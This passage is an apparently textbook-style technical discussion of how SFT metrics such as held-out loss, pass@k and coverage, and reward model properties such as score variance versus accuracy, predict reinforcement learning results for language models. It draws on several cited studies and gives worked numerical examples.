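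This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues, whose models became flatter as training went on. The two teams measured nearly the same thing. Liu and colleagues measured flatness by the sum of the loss's second derivatives, and adding small random noise of variance γ² to the weights raises the loss by about γ²/2 times that sum. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues' models had almost nothing left to learn, whereas the overtrained models were still learning new features. In the overtraining paper's simplified theory, each new feature is one more thing that noise can damage.

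It is unclear how much this matters for larger models. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B at around 2.5 trillion tokens, but not in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion. If the threshold grew in proportion to parameter count, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens. Proportional growth is only a guess, but recent small models are trained on comparable amounts, such as 15 trillion tokens for Llama-3-8B.

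### Better answers with a higher held-out loss

Within SFT, held-out loss can rise while the answers get better, as happened with InstructGPT's SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues chose those models by reward model score, and did the same for the GPT-3 baselines they fine-tuned on about a million examples from public datasets.

The two measures can diverge because the loss is computed on one reference answer, while a rater judges whatever the model writes. Suppose a prompt has ten equally good answers, and the held-out reference is equally likely to be any of them.

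| | Early in SFT | Late in SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's favourite good answer | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Probability of each of the other nine good answers | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Total probability of bad answers | 0.40 | 0.055 |
| Average loss on the reference, nats per answer | 2.81 | 4.78 |
| Chance that a sampled answer is good | 60% | 94.5% |

The later model writes a good answer far more often, but its loss is higher because the reference is usually one of the nine answers it now almost never gives.

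The same narrowing is harmful when the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the early model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time, and the late model 0.1% of the time. In 64 attempts, the early model has a 96% chance of answering correctly at least once, and the late model 6%. This matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce a right answer that the policy samples.

### SFT measurements that predict reinforcement learning results

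The SFT model with the best scores is often not the best starting point for reinforcement learning. For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO on mathematics problems. In one set of Llama 3 8B models, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning.

Training for eight epochs on the same SFT data gave higher accuracy after SFT than training for two, but a worse result after reinforcement learning. Training only on the shortest solutions also raised SFT accuracy quickly, but led to a worse final model than training on a random sample. With Qwen3-4B-Base, more SFT epochs made the final model worse, even though SFT had greatly improved the starting score.

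Kang and colleagues then tested two other predictors. One was the loss on held-out SFT examples. The other was pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. If a model answers a problem n times and gets it right c times, an unbiased estimate of pass@k is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

They used 256 attempts. A problem solved in only 4 of those has a pass@1 of 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%.

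The table shows how well each measurement predicted the order of the SFT models by their results after reinforcement learning. The values are Spearman's rank correlations, which are 1 if the predicted and actual orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| What differed between SFT models | Measurement after SFT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Average accuracy of one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
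| | Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Choice of SFT examples | Average accuracy of one attempt | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| | Pass@64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Kang and colleagues found that a higher held-out loss went with a smaller gain from reinforcement learning. So the overfitting that did no visible harm to InstructGPT's SFT models may still be a sign that they would gain less from the next stage. Ouyang and colleagues' selection rule finds the SFT model that people like best, which isn't necessarily the one that PPO can improve most. The two studies differ too much to settle this, because InstructGPT was trained against a learned reward model with a KL penalty, while Kang and colleagues used checkable answers.

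Held-out loss alone isn't enough to choose a model either. Kang and colleagues suggest ruling out models that have both a higher loss and lower accuracy than another candidate, then ranking the rest by pass@64. They also found that training for one epoch usually gave worse results than training for two epochs on half as many examples, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Held-out loss has no entry in the lower part of the table because each group of SFT examples had its own validation set, so the losses aren't comparable across groups. Pass@64 is comparable because every model attempts the same problems, but it needs at least 64 responses to each problem, which takes a lot of compute when responses are long.

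The correlations come from two models on mathematics. The Qwen models contributed no correlations because they all had similar scores after reinforcement learning, regardless of their SFT.

### Coverage of correct answers

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a theory of why a measure like pass@64 should predict better than loss. They study best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N responses and keeps the best, because earlier work found that it indicates how well a model will do after reinforcement learning. Best-of-N fails when the model gives good responses too little probability to find them in N attempts. Their measure, the coverage profile, is

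$$\operatorname{Cov}_N = P_{y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where π_D is the distribution that the training data came from and π is the model. It is the share of responses in the data that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so lower is better. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and an average can hide a few very large values.

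Suppose every response in the data is correct. On every prompt, Model A gives correct responses a total probability of 5%, split among them in the same proportions as in the data. Model B matches the data exactly on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% it gives each correct response only e⁻²⁰ times its probability in the data.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the data, nats per response | 3.0 | 2.0 |
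| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 0.10 |
| Success with one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Success with 100 attempts | 99.4% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and is far better with one attempt, but model A is better with 100. In GRPO with groups of eight responses, about a third of model A's groups contain a correct answer to learn from. Model B's groups are either all correct or all wrong, so they provide almost no training signal.

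Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this in small models trained on a graph-reasoning task. KL improved throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. KL and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

A low loss guarantees some coverage, since Cov_N can't exceed KL / (ln N − 1), where KL is the KL divergence. For long responses, this guarantee is nearly useless. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which makes the bound uninformative until N exceeds about 60,000. In the graph task, actual coverage was much better than the bound guarantees. KL grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage after training hardly changed. A large total loss on long responses is therefore not a reason to expect reinforcement learning to fail.

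Coverage is mainly an explanatory tool, because calculating it requires the true probabilities of the text. For problems with checkable answers, pass@k is the practical substitute.

### Reward model accuracy and the policy it trains

A reward model can get close to its final accuracy well before it is ready for PPO. Zheng and colleagues trained English and Chinese reward models for 1,000 steps, slightly more than one epoch, and accuracy improved little after step 200. But when they started PPO from the 200-step model, the results were unsatisfactory. They concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model.

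In their set-up, the reward model supplied both the scores and the critic's initial parameters, so either could be the cause. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and the gaps between scores often keep growing after the order has settled. The 200-step model may therefore have given good and bad responses scores that were too similar. It may also have been a worse starting point for the critic.

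*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy improves slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

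Suppose a policy writes responses A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time, and people prefer A to B and B to C. One reward model scores A, B and C as 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them as 1, 0.9 and −1. Both rank every pair correctly and use the same range, but the variance of the reward over the policy's responses is 0.27 with the first model and 0.04 with the second. The gradient towards A is about seven times smaller with the second model, because most of that model's range separates A and B from C, which the policy rarely writes.

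GRPO should partly compensate for this, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores within each group, which enlarges small gaps between them along with any noise. Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications of their theory hold for both GRPO and RLOO.

In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO and used a strong reward model, instead of people, to provide the "ground truth" scores. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also built one with perfect accuracy but low variance by shrinking the gaps between the ground-truth scores without changing their order.

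| Reward used for training | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

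After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with the reward model's accuracy on the dataset's responses. The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised it faster than training on the ground truth.

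The negative correlation with accuracy depends heavily on the choice of reward models, since two of the seven are perfectly accurate but have the lowest variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters. The model with the shrunken gaps is stronger evidence for variance because it is otherwise almost identical to the ground truth.

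The reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. With the imperfect reward models, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as in other cases of over-optimisation. The average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the early gain in ground-truth reward better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the ground-truth reward. Before reinforcement learning, a developer can check the variance by sampling several responses to each training prompt from the SFT model and scoring them with the reward model. The reward model's held-out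 loss can't replace this check if the test pairs came from other models.
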